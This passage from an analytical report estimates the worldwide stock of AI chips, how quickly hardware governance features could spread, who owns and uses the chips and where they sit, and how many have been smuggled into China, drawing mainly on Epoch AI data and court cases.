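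Some of the strongest demand may come from China. ServerNews notes that Chinese companies want the H200, two generations behind Nvidia's newest design, because it outperforms domestic chips. Alpine Macro expects the black market to keep supplying Chinese buyers. Used chips suit that trade because their first owners may have stopped tracking them and the manufacturer's records end with the original sale.

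Repair also keeps restricted chips running in China. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms there repaired Nvidia AI chips, mostly H100s and A100s, and that one company in Shenzhen handled up to 500 a month. Their repair records would help estimate how many restricted chips the country has, but only when combined with a failure rate. At 500 a month, the Shenzhen company would repair 6,000 chips a year. Its customers would own 600,000 chips if 1% needed repair each year, but about 67,000 if 9% did.

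## Calculating the stock in service and how fast it renews

Estimates of sales, failures and retirements come together in one calculation, which multiplies each past year's sales by the share of those chips still in service and adds up the results:

stock today = sum over past years of (chips sold that year × share still in service at their age)

If failures and retirements happen independently, an analyst can calculate the share of chips still in service by multiplying the share that has not failed by the share that has not been retired. Suppose 5% of a batch has failed after five years and operators have retired 40% of the chips that still work. Then 57% of the batch remains in service (0.95 × 0.60).

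### A worked example with Nvidia's chips

The table below applies the formula to Nvidia, which has the longest consistent series in the sales data. The figures for 2022 to 2024 are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. The 2025 figure is the estimate through October, extended to December at the previous quarter's rate. Ages run from the middle of each year, and all quantities are in millions of H100e.

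The last three columns show what remains at different loss rates. The 1% annual rate is close to the replacement rate on the Delta supercomputer. The 9% rate comes from the faults that interrupted Meta's training run, so it probably overstates permanent failures. The constant rate of 0.3, which the *GATE* economic model reportedly uses, removes 26% of the remaining chips each year.

| Year of sale | Sold | Age at end of 2025 | Left at 1% a year | Left at 9% a year | Left at a rate of 0.3 |
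| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 0.27 | 3.5 years | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 2023 | 1.10 | 2.5 years | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 2024 | 3.32 | 1.5 years | 3.27 | 2.88 | 2.12 |
| 2025 | 8.40 | 0.5 years | 8.36 | 8.01 | 7.23 |
| Total | 13.09 | | 12.96 | 11.95 | 9.96 |

The highest loss rate is about 30 times the lowest, but it reduces the stock by less than a quarter because Nvidia sold 64% of this computing power in 2025, and even fragile chips mostly survive their first few months. Using a loss rate of 9% instead of 1% changes the total by 8%, which is less than the uncertainty in the sales estimates (about 17% either way for Nvidia).

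The table leaves out chips sold before 2022. Epoch AI starts its data there because it thinks chips typically last three to six years and because sales have grown so fast that later chips make up nearly all of the stock. Omitting the earlier chips is reasonable when estimating computing power. If Nvidia's total grew 2.3 times a year, the total at the end of 2021 was 3.6% of the total four years later. The omission matters more when counting chips, because their number has grown more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in the leading systems grew 1.6 times a year, and that performance per chip grew at the same rate. If the number of chips worldwide also grew 1.6 times a year, the omitted chips would be 15% of all chips ever sold.

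### When the lifetime matters

A simple model shows why the assumed lifetime has so little effect at present. Suppose shipments grow at a steady exponential rate r and every chip serves exactly L years. Shipments a years ago were then e^(−ra) times today's. Over the whole past they add up to 1/r times today's yearly shipments, and the chips older than L years add up to e^(−rL)/r. The ratio of the two sums is

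retired share of all chips ever shipped = e^(−rL)

where r is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so growth of 2.3 times a year means r = 0.83. The result also follows without calculus. If every chip serves three years, the retired chips are those shipped more than three years ago. At 2.3 times a year, the total shipped by then was 1/12 of today's total, because 2.3 × 2.3 × 2.3 is about 12.

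| Yearly growth in shipments | Status | Retired if L = 3 | Retired if L = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 times | Assumption | 58% | 33% |
| 1.6 times | Chip numbers in leading systems | 24% | 6% |
| 2.3 times | Assumption, based on an older Nvidia series | 8% | 0.7% |
| 2.5 times | Epoch AI's measured rate for computing power since 2024 | 6% | 0.4% |

If chips instead leave service at a constant rate λ, the share of all shipped chips still in service is r ÷ (r + λ). With growth of 2.5 times a year and λ = 0.3, the share is 75%, close to the 76% in the Nvidia table. With growth of 1.2 times a year and the same λ, it is 38%.

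The growth rate of 1.2 roughly matches the growth in the number of chips Nvidia sold last year. The estimates imply that sales rose from 3.8 million chips in 2024 to about 4.3 million in 2025, a factor of 1.1, while the computing power sold grew by a factor of 2.5. If Nvidia's own, higher count of Blackwell chips is right, the number of chips grew by a factor of about 1.25. One year of slow growth does not establish a steady trend, especially since the count tripled the year before. Still, a regulator who keeps a list of individual chips will notice retirements sooner than an analyst who adds up computing power.

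The lifetime will start to matter for computing power when growth slows. To illustrate, we can start from a rough projection of 33 million H100e sold worldwide in 2026 and assume that sales then stay at that level.

| Worldwide stock, million H100e | Every chip serves 3 years | Every chip serves 6 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2026 | 51 | 53 |
| End of 2030 | 99 | 178 |

The gap grows from 4% to 44% in four years, so analysts who ignore retirement today will need good evidence about it within a few years of a slowdown. They would have to start collecting the records well before then.

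The delay before chips enter service matters more when growth is fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a delay between Nvidia recording a sale and the chips becoming available to OpenAI. A delay of d years multiplies the stock in service by e^(−rd). With growth of 2.5 times a year, a three-month delay for every chip would make the stock in service 20% smaller, whereas cutting the service life from six years to three would make it only 6% smaller. With growth of 1.2 times a year, the same delay would reduce the stock by less than 5%. Estimates of today's stock should therefore focus more on chips waiting in warehouses and unfinished data centers than on failure rates.

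### If production stopped

If an agreement or a war ended AI chip production, no new chips would replace those lost, so the loss rate would determine how long the existing stock lasted.

| Years after the last delivery | Left at 1% a year | Left at 9% a year | Left at a rate of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 91% | 74% |
| 3 | 97% | 75% | 41% |
| 5 | 95% | 62% | 22% |
| 10 | 90% | 39% | 5% |

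The stock would halve in 69 years at the lowest loss rate, in about seven at 9%, and in a little over two at a rate of 0.3. A government hoping that a halt would soon reduce the world's computing power would get that result at a rate of 0.3, but not at the lowest rate. The evidence on failures is much closer to the 69-year figure, at least for young chips.

Assuming a fixed service life gives an even wider spread of results. If production stopped after years of growing 2.5-fold annually, 94% of the stock would remain three years later if operators kept retiring chips at six years old, but none would remain if they retired them at three. The second result is unrealistic, since owners who couldn't get replacements would keep using chips that still worked.

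The 1% column also has a weakness, since it assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones. At current growth, the average chip is about 13 months old. Three years into a halt, the average age would be just over four years, past the age at which failures on the Titan supercomputer first peaked. Repairs and parts from dead boards would slow the decline, and a hidden defect like Titan's could speed it up. No published evidence from current designs shows which effect is larger.

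The effect of a halt also depends on whether factories may finish the wafers they have already started. If the rule banned only new wafers, between 22 and 34 weeks' worth of chips would still arrive. With wafer starts growing 2.5-fold a year, those chips would add 47% to 82% to the stock before it began to shrink.

### How quickly a new feature spreads

The same model shows how long a government must wait for a new hardware feature to become common. Suppose every chip shipped from a certain date carries the feature. T years later, the chips that carry it are those less than T years old, and the whole stock consists of chips less than L years old. For T up to L,

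share of the stock with the feature = (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (1 − e^(−rL))

The table uses a service life of six years.

| Yearly growth in shipments | Share after 2 years | Share after 4 years | Years to reach 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33% | 67% | 5.4 |
| 1.2 times | 46% | 78% | 5.0 |
| 1.6 times | 65% | 90% | 4.0 |
| 2.3 times | 82% | 97% | 2.7 |
| 2.5 times | 84% | 98% | 2.5 |

When growth is high, the feature spreads because new chips outnumber old ones, even if hardly any old chips are retired. When growth is low, it spreads mainly through replacement, so a shorter service life speeds it up. With growth of 1.2 times, shortening L to 3 raises the share after two years from 46% to 73%. If production halted, the share would stay roughly where it was, unless chips without the feature failed or were retired sooner than the rest.

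Nvidia's Hopper generation offers a check on the formula. The H100 has a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the chip that can prove to an outsider what software the chip has loaded. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers Nvidia's version the most relevant for governing AI because it sits on the AI chip itself. If every Hopper and Blackwell chip has this feature, then by the end of September 2024, two years after H100 sales began to pick up, chips with it made up 78% of the Nvidia chips sold since the start of 2022 and 91% of their computing power. By October 2025 the shares were 89% and 97%. All four figures are somewhat too high because they leave out older chips.

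These results are near the 84% that the formula gives for two years of growth at 2.5 times a year. The share of chips was lower than the share of computing power partly because Nvidia kept selling the older A100 until the end of 2023, whereas the formula assumes that sales switch entirely to the newer chips on the first day. A law could require such a switch, but manufacturers would probably ask for permission to sell their remaining stock.

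With total computing power growing 2.3 times a year, the chips sold before any given date fall to half of the total within ten months. Epoch AI reports that older Nvidia generations fall below half of cumulative computing power around four years after their introduction. This period is longer because it starts when a generation goes on sale, and Nvidia keeps selling it for years.

Even when most of the stock has the feature, a large amount of hardware can still lack it. Suppose every new chip carried the feature from January 2027, when the projected worldwide stock is 53 million H100e, and the stock kept growing 2.5 times a year. Two years later, 84% of the stock would have the feature, but almost all of the original 53 million H100e would still be running without it. That is more than twice the computing power that all the companies in Epoch AI's dataset had sold through 2025. Broad coverage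 would help a regulator see most AI work, but it would do much less to stop a developer who only needs enough old chips for one large training run.

### Published timelines for hardware features

The best-known schedule for adding security controls to AI chips comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for CNAS, a Washington think tank. It proposes a security module on every data center AI chip that would block the chip unless it had current software and, where a rule requires one, a valid operating license. Today's chips already have some of the components. The hard part is protecting the module from an owner who can open the server and attack the chip directly. The report estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years of dedicated technical work to develop the module.

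According to Ansari, the same report allows a further four years for "sufficiently widespread deployment", for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. If companies had started in January 2024, deployment would be complete between mid-2029 and early 2032. If they start at the end of 2026, it would be complete between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

The lower estimate of 18 months for development looks optimistic if it includes production, because a year of design and two fast passes through the factory take about 22 months. Eighteen months would be enough only if engineers could add the feature to a chip already in development.

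The four years allowed for deployment look longer than necessary at present growth. Ansari doesn't say what share of chips must have the feature for it to count as sufficiently widespread. If 90% is enough, the model shows deployment taking two and a half years at growth of 2.5 times a year, which would cut the whole schedule to between 4 and 6.5 years. Four years would be about right at 1.6 times a year but too short at 1.2 times, because only 78% of chips would have the feature by then. The four-year figure therefore depends on an unstated assumption about future chip sales, and a sharp slowdown would add about a year to it.

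Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a similar total in a different way. They describe a "guarantee processor", a small auditable chip that would monitor an AI chip's work and certify that it followed agreed rules, inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. They roughly estimate that changing all leading chip designs would take one to four years. Based on earlier Epoch AI research, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the old chips to stop being useful for frontier AI development, which gives a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

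Petrie and Aarne's endpoint is the frontier lifespan of the old designs, which can pass while many old chips are still in service. With growth of 1.2 times a year, only about three-quarters of the stock would carry the feature after 3.9 years. The better endpoint depends on the rule. A limit on the largest training runs needs to cover the chips that developers use for them, while a rule on chip location needs to cover old chips too. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that slower growth would lengthen their estimate.

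They also want the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, because developers may still be using data centers built between 2025 and 2030 long afterward. Their fastest schedule, counted from their April 2025 report, ends around the start of 2029. Building the feature into new chips would therefore miss their target by more than a year, which is a good reason to look for ways to modify existing chips.

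*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a blog post on forecasting AI, suggests taking about a year off the CNAS timeline for the full solution because some development has begun since that estimate. It adds that CNAS seems to assume chip companies will lead the work, which so far they haven't done on tamper protection. The one-year saving is therefore a guess, and if Nvidia's engineers are working on other things, a schedule that depends on them has hardly started.

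Ansari adds that time is a constraint. A few governments can impose a feature on nearly all advanced chips only while a few companies make them, and China is spending heavily to end its dependence on those companies. If a tenth of shipments came from factories not subject to the rule, coverage could not exceed 90%, however long the regulator waited.

### What updates can add to existing chips

A feature that works on existing circuits avoids the wait for new chips. Petrie and Aarne distinguish ordinary software, which runs on the processors that manage the AI chips, from firmware, the low-level code inside the chip and its supporting parts. A chip with "secure boot" runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, so firmware is harder to replace than ordinary software, and outsiders need the manufacturer's help to change it.

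| Feature | What an update can add | What needs new hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location check | Timed replies to known servers | Strong protection against tampering |
| Operating license | An early version in signed firmware | A hardened security module |
| Record of work done | Signed logs of software and data | Checks that the operator can't bypass |
| Count of operations | Readings from existing counters | A tamper-resistant meter |
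| Physical protection | Nothing | A sealed enclosure |

The location check, which some lawmakers want to make mandatory, is the most practical of these. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. A slower reply is inconclusive, because network delays could have caused it. Ansari cites an estimate that a system of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates the software version as feasible in the near term. The method fails if the owner can extract the key and have another machine answer.

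An operating license is a code that the chip's maker or a regulator renews periodically. CNAS suggests using firmware updates to add early versions of these licenses to chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion. According to Petrie and Aarne, an attacker can sometimes defeat secure boot by disturbing a chip's voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature. Well-designed chips repeat the check to catch this. The attack also requires physical access, which makes it less attractive for unlocking thousands of servers, though it is still a serious problem for a single smuggled one.

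With software logging, the hardware signs a record of the programs and data that a developer loaded, and an auditor checks the signatures. These logs can help the developer prove what it did, but they can't force it to follow a rule, and it can still run other work without the logging software. Petrie and Aarne think these logs could be enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to cheat would be hard to hide, but not against a government with unrestricted access to its own chips. In April 2025, Nvidia's version also worked only within a single server, while a frontier training run uses thousands of chips at once.

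The H100 already has counters that track operations, memory use and power, but Nvidia built them to help programmers find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against an owner who wants to cheat. One proposed meter would instead spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100's area. Designers would have to include these circuits before tape-out because no update can add them later.

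Retrofitted hardware lies between the two. Operators could replace the network card, which carries the data passing between servers, with one that checks whether the rules are being followed. They could also plug a guarantee processor into a spare storage-drive slot. Each tray in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks has eight of these slots, and operators may not use them all. Either device could work with old chips without the wait for a new design, but somebody would have to manufacture it, install it and stop the owner from disconnecting it.

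The reach of an update depends on the owners:

share covered = share of chips with the necessary circuits × share whose owners install the update

If 89% of chips had the circuits and the owners of 90% of those installed the update, 80% of all chips would be covered within months. At current growth, a new hardware feature would take almost two years from its first deliveries to reach the same share. But smuggled chips would be overrepresented among the uncovered ones, because their owners have a strong reason to refuse the update. If the uncovered chips failed at 1% a year and nobody retired them, 95% of them would still be running without the feature five years later.

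## Who owns the chips, where they are and how much they are used

A government has to know who owns the chips to get an update installed. Chip makers keep their customer lists private, so analysts divide estimated sales among buyers using company filings, announced purchases and research firms' estimates. The results are fairly good for about a dozen large owners but poor for everyone else.

### Dividing sales among owners

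Nvidia's chips are the hardest to assign to owners, because the company has many customers and often sells through server makers. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements to investors that roughly half of its data center revenue comes from "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centers (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle). It then uses analysts' estimates to split that half among them. Bloomberg's analysts estimate that Microsoft accounts for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data centers brought in about 88% of that revenue in 2024, so if Microsoft bought only data center products, its share of data center revenue was 19 ÷ 88, or about 21%.

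Capital spending provides only a loose check. Meta's share in 2024 was about 11%. Epoch AI raised it to 13% for 2025, because keeping it at 11% would have meant that Nvidia received a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in a year when AI was driving that spending up. But when Epoch AI estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, it got 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, about a seventh lower than the shares it uses for 2025. Announced purchases are also inconclusive. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year. The research firm Omdia later estimated 224,000, possibly for only part of the year, and Meta never confirmed a number.

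CoreWeave is much better documented. Before listing its shares, it disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, up from 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts a year earlier. Each added GPU therefore needed about 1,472 watts, including its share of the server and network. For 2025, it disclosed only that its power capacity had reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI divided the new capacity by the power that newer chips need and estimated that CoreWeave had 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e.

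It is easy to tell who owned Google's and Amazon's own chips through 2025, because both companies kept all of them. That is changing for Google's TPUs, of which Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth. The one gigawatt of TPUs that Broadcom plans to supply in 2026 would be roughly 600,000 chips.

### How much of the total has a named owner

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data to study how much hardware could escape an international agreement. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company.

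| Owner | Millions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese customers as a group | 1.12 | 6% |
| Others, known and unknown | 3.36 | 17% |

The figures, including the 1.12 million for China, are labelled as chips but must be in H100 equivalents (H100e). Huawei alone sold an estimated 1.25 million chips in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI assigns all of them to China. In H100e the figures fit, with about 0.7 million from Huawei and 0.4 million from Nvidia's official sales. The mistake is easy to miss because the number of physical chips in the world is also roughly 19 million, going by the estimates for each designer. However, Huawei's share of the world total is about 7% by number of chips and less than 4% by computing power.

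Epoch AI multiplied estimated sales by estimated shares and did not physically track chips to buyers such as Microsoft, so "traced" overstates what it did. The figure for "others" is what remains after subtracting the named companies' chips, so errors in the larger shares carry over into it. If the total for named companies were 5% too high, the others would have 4.1 million H100e instead of 3.36 million.

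Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of the remaining owners, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is weak because a modest error in the shares attributed to named owners could amount to almost as many chips, and a well-known company could also run a secret site.

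Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the total, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI puts the five hyperscalers' combined share at 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

Far less of the total has a known location. Koopmanschap and Barten could place only 15% of it in identified facilities, but that figure is out of date. Epoch AI's facility database began in November 2025 with 13 large American sites (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

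### Identifying the buildings

Epoch AI learns of most sites from news reports, company announcements and earlier research, and then looks for them in satellite images. Cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Local permits add details that images can't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so operators normally need an air quality permit, which gives the generators' number and capacity and often names the site's owner.

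The cooling equipment gives an estimate of the power available for computing, and the power gives an estimate of the number of chips:

computing power supply = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = computing power supply ÷ power per chip, with its share of the server and network

At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow stated in a permit corresponds to about 212 megawatts. Most estimates are less accurate. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and misidentifying the cooling system can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for one building.

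The number of chips is even less certain if nobody has disclosed the chip model. Based on Epoch AI's power figures, 100 megawatts can run about 68,000 H100s or about 48,000 B200s, and that many B200s equal 120,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI usually infers the model from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier. The facility estimates therefore depend partly on the ownership estimates, and for xAI the ownership estimate comes from the facilities. Agreement between the two datasets is thus weaker evidence than if they were independent.

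### What satellite images showed in Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with public statements. In October 2024, the data center company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. Images confirm the groundwork. On 21 April 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the visible frame neared completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". In the same April statement, it moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, so an analyst who relied on the original announcement would have counted the site's chips more than a year too early.

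The Memphis site is Colossus, xAI's first large data center. The local utility had published the capacity of two of the site's substations, 8 and 150 megawatts. Images showed a third substation about as large as the 150-megawatt one, which suggested another 150 megawatts, and the utility later announced that amount. Estimates based on the cooling equipment were less precise, running from about 200 to 500 megawatts. That range includes the expected 300 but is too wide to indicate much about the number of chips. Images were more useful for counting outdoor equipment. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines by April 2025, although the permits on offer covered 15, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

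The study's author also worked on Epoch AI's facility database, so the Memphis case demonstrates the method more than it tests it. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that images are better for following construction at a known site than for finding sites or monitoring work inside them. It doubts that analysts can find even very large data centers without prior information, because the buildings may look too generic.

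### The claim about 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about large sites. They say satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, which they equate with about 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones. Their main evidence is a classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognized every test facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier's limit could be anywhere in that range. Recognizing a data center in an image of the right place is also easier than searching a whole country for one. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis.

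Detection should get harder at around this size because cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A row of them beside a small building is unusual, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A one-megawatt data center can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container. Owners can also avoid detection at larger sizes by hiding the equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

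A limit set in megawatts also allows more hidden computing power as chips improve. Ten megawatts of B200s provide about 1.8 times as many H100-equivalents (H100e) as ten megawatts of H100s.

### Whose computing power it is

Epoch AI estimates that Stargate Abilene, a data center in Texas, had about 510,000 H100 equivalents in March 2026. Several parties could reasonably claim the data center as their own.

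| Question | Answer | Why a government might ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns the site? | Crusoe and Blue Owl, at least in part | To get access to the building |
| Who owns the chips? | Oracle, according to press reports | To have an update installed |
| Who uses the chips? | OpenAI | To limit what developers train |
| Which country are they in? | The United States | To know whose law applies on site |

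Epoch AI attributes these chips to Oracle. OpenAI has no known stake in the site, so a list of owners would leave it out even though its models run there. A list of users would also be incomplete, because contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret.

In Abilene, the owner, host and user are all American. But Oracle also rents computing power to ByteDance, reportedly from data centers outside China, so those chips have an American owner and a Chinese user but are in a third country. Only 32 countries host data centers for advanced AI development, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, and American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work. Counts by location will therefore differ from counts by operator in many host countries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives no breakdown by country.

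The leading AI developers have the largest gap between the chips they own and the chips they use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e, almost all of them rented, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
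| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The developers rarely disclose how many chips they use, so these estimates rely on power capacity and spending, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* explains. The estimate for OpenAI is among the better ones because the company has disclosed its total power capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The range for Google DeepMind is wide because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its 5 million H100e among DeepMind, cloud customers, and products such as search and advertising.

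The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, about 30% of the 20.2 million sold. The share of running chips was probably somewhat higher, because the sales total includes chips that owners had not yet installed. These amounts can't be added to the owners' totals, which already include them. Most of OpenAI's computing power, for example, is in the fleets of Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

### How much work the chips do

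The work that chips deliver over a period is

work delivered = chips × peak speed × utilization × hours

Utilization here means the chips' average speed as a share of their peak speed, including idle time. Published utilization figures usually measure something else.

Cloud companies care about the share of hours they can sell. To check its estimate of CoreWeave's fleet, Epoch AI assumed rents of $2 an hour for Hopper chips and $3 for Blackwells, with 80% utilization. This gave revenue of $4.93 billion for 2025, close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave reported. The match doesn't show that utilization was 80%, because if rents were 10% lower, the same fleet would have needed 92% utilization to earn what CoreWeave reported.

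Electricity use is another indication of how much chips are used. Because of idle time and maintenance, AI data centers typically draw an average of only 60% to 80% of their power capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. But an idle chip still draws some power, and a busy one may spend much of its time waiting for data.

One of the best public figures for the speed of busy chips is from Meta, which reported that its H100s reached 38% to 43% of their peak 16-bit speed while training Llama 3 405B in 2024. The H100e is based on the H100's peak 8-bit speed, which is twice as high, so Meta's chips ran at only about 20% of that speed. If chips were busy 70% of the time and ran at 20% of their 8-bit peak while busy, a million H100e would do as much work as 140,000 H100s running constantly at that peak. Chips may reach a higher share of the peak in training runs that use 8-bit numbers, and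 a lower share when serving users if memory is the bottleneck.

Evidence on the split between training and serving users is even scarcer. Using reported figures, Epoch AI finds that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and development and serving users in 2025. In 2024, research and development took a larger share, most of which went to experiments rather than final training runs. A government that assumed half of OpenAI's chips were training its next model would therefore probably overestimate the size of that run. The split also can't be applied to the whole stock of AI chips, since OpenAI used less than a tenth of it.

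No public data series records how many hours chips run, how close they come to peak speed, or how their owners divide them between training and serving users. Cloud companies must know how many hours they rent out, since they bill for those hours, but a customer that rents a whole cluster may be the only one that knows what ran on it.

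## Estimating how many chips are smuggled

Epoch AI separately estimates the smuggled chips that its ownership data leaves out. In April 2026, it estimated that 660,000 H100e of computing power had been taken into China in violation of US export controls through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. World sales already include these chips, so adding them to the world total would count them twice. If all of them are among the 3.36 million H100e that the ownership data lists under "others", moving them to China's total would raise it from 1.12 million to about 1.8 million and leave 2.7 million under "others".

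The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which US rules generally allow.

A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain (diversion), and someone has to supply it to a user in China (resale). Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips twice, once by estimating diversion and once by estimating resale. Both estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to get a range of results.

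### Starting from alleged cases

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025. They total about 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up about 90% of that. Prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker Supermicro conspired to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI converts to 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, accounts for another 111,000 H100e that are allegedly missing. Ten smaller cases add roughly 30,000 H100e.

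The conversion for Supermicro implies about $31,000 per chip, which is close to the price of the chips alone. If the servers cost 38% more than their chips, as in one estimate for the H100, the same money bought about 58,000 chips.

The model then corrects for chips that never reached China, for inaccurate reports and for cases nobody has detected:

total = alleged H100e × share that reached China × accuracy of reports ÷ detection rate

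For Supermicro, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers reached China. For Megaspeed, it allows anything from none of the missing chips to all of them. Using the midpoints and counting the smaller cases in full gives 106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000 = 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of reports is 80%, which lowers this to 153,000. The rest depends on the detection rate:

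| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled, H100e |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 50% | 306,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

The full simulation has a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate from 80% to 10% covers nearly the same range, so the other inputs hardly matter by comparison.

The detection rate is also the input with the least evidence. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, influenced by estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that detection should be easier than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This is a reasonable argument for setting the rate above the share of shipments that officials intercept, but it doesn't show how far above. Epoch AI gives the upper limit as 80% in one place and 60% in another.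 At 60%, the total would be 255,000.

Another weakness is using one detection rate for every case. Large schemes leave more invoices and involve more people, so they are probably easier to detect. If the detection rate were 80% for the two large cases and 25% for the small ones, the total would be only about 257,000 H100e. But a single undiscovered scheme as large as the alleged Supermicro one would add as many as 141,000 H100e, and two known cases are too few to estimate how many others of that size exist.

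### What the courts have added

With a detection rate of 25% and an accuracy of 80%, every 10,000 H100e in a known case adds 32,000 to the estimated total. Court findings about one large case can therefore change the estimate substantially.

In October 2026, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to Supermicro, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Supermicro said it was not a defendant. Its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November, and a third defendant was still a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

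Sun's plea makes it much harder to dismiss the case as a false allegation, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China. Prosecutors have specified $510 million worth, and also say most of the servers went there. At the same mix of chips, $510 million is about 29,000 H100e. With that figure and a 25% detection rate, the calculation above gives a total of 366,000. Using the full $2.5 billion gives 725,000.

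Other cases show how far the headline amount can exceed what arrived:

| Case | Amount involved | Reached China | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hao Global, United States | $160.8 million | About $50 million | 31% |
| Servers exported from Taiwan | 130 servers | 74 servers | 57% |
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion | At least $510 million | At least 20% |

The Hao Global figures come from a guilty plea that prosecutors announced in December 2025. According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, the larger amount includes chips the company only tried to buy. Epoch AI correctly counts only the 1,776 chips believed to have arrived, which works out at about $28,000 each. The Taiwanese and Supermicro amounts are still allegations.

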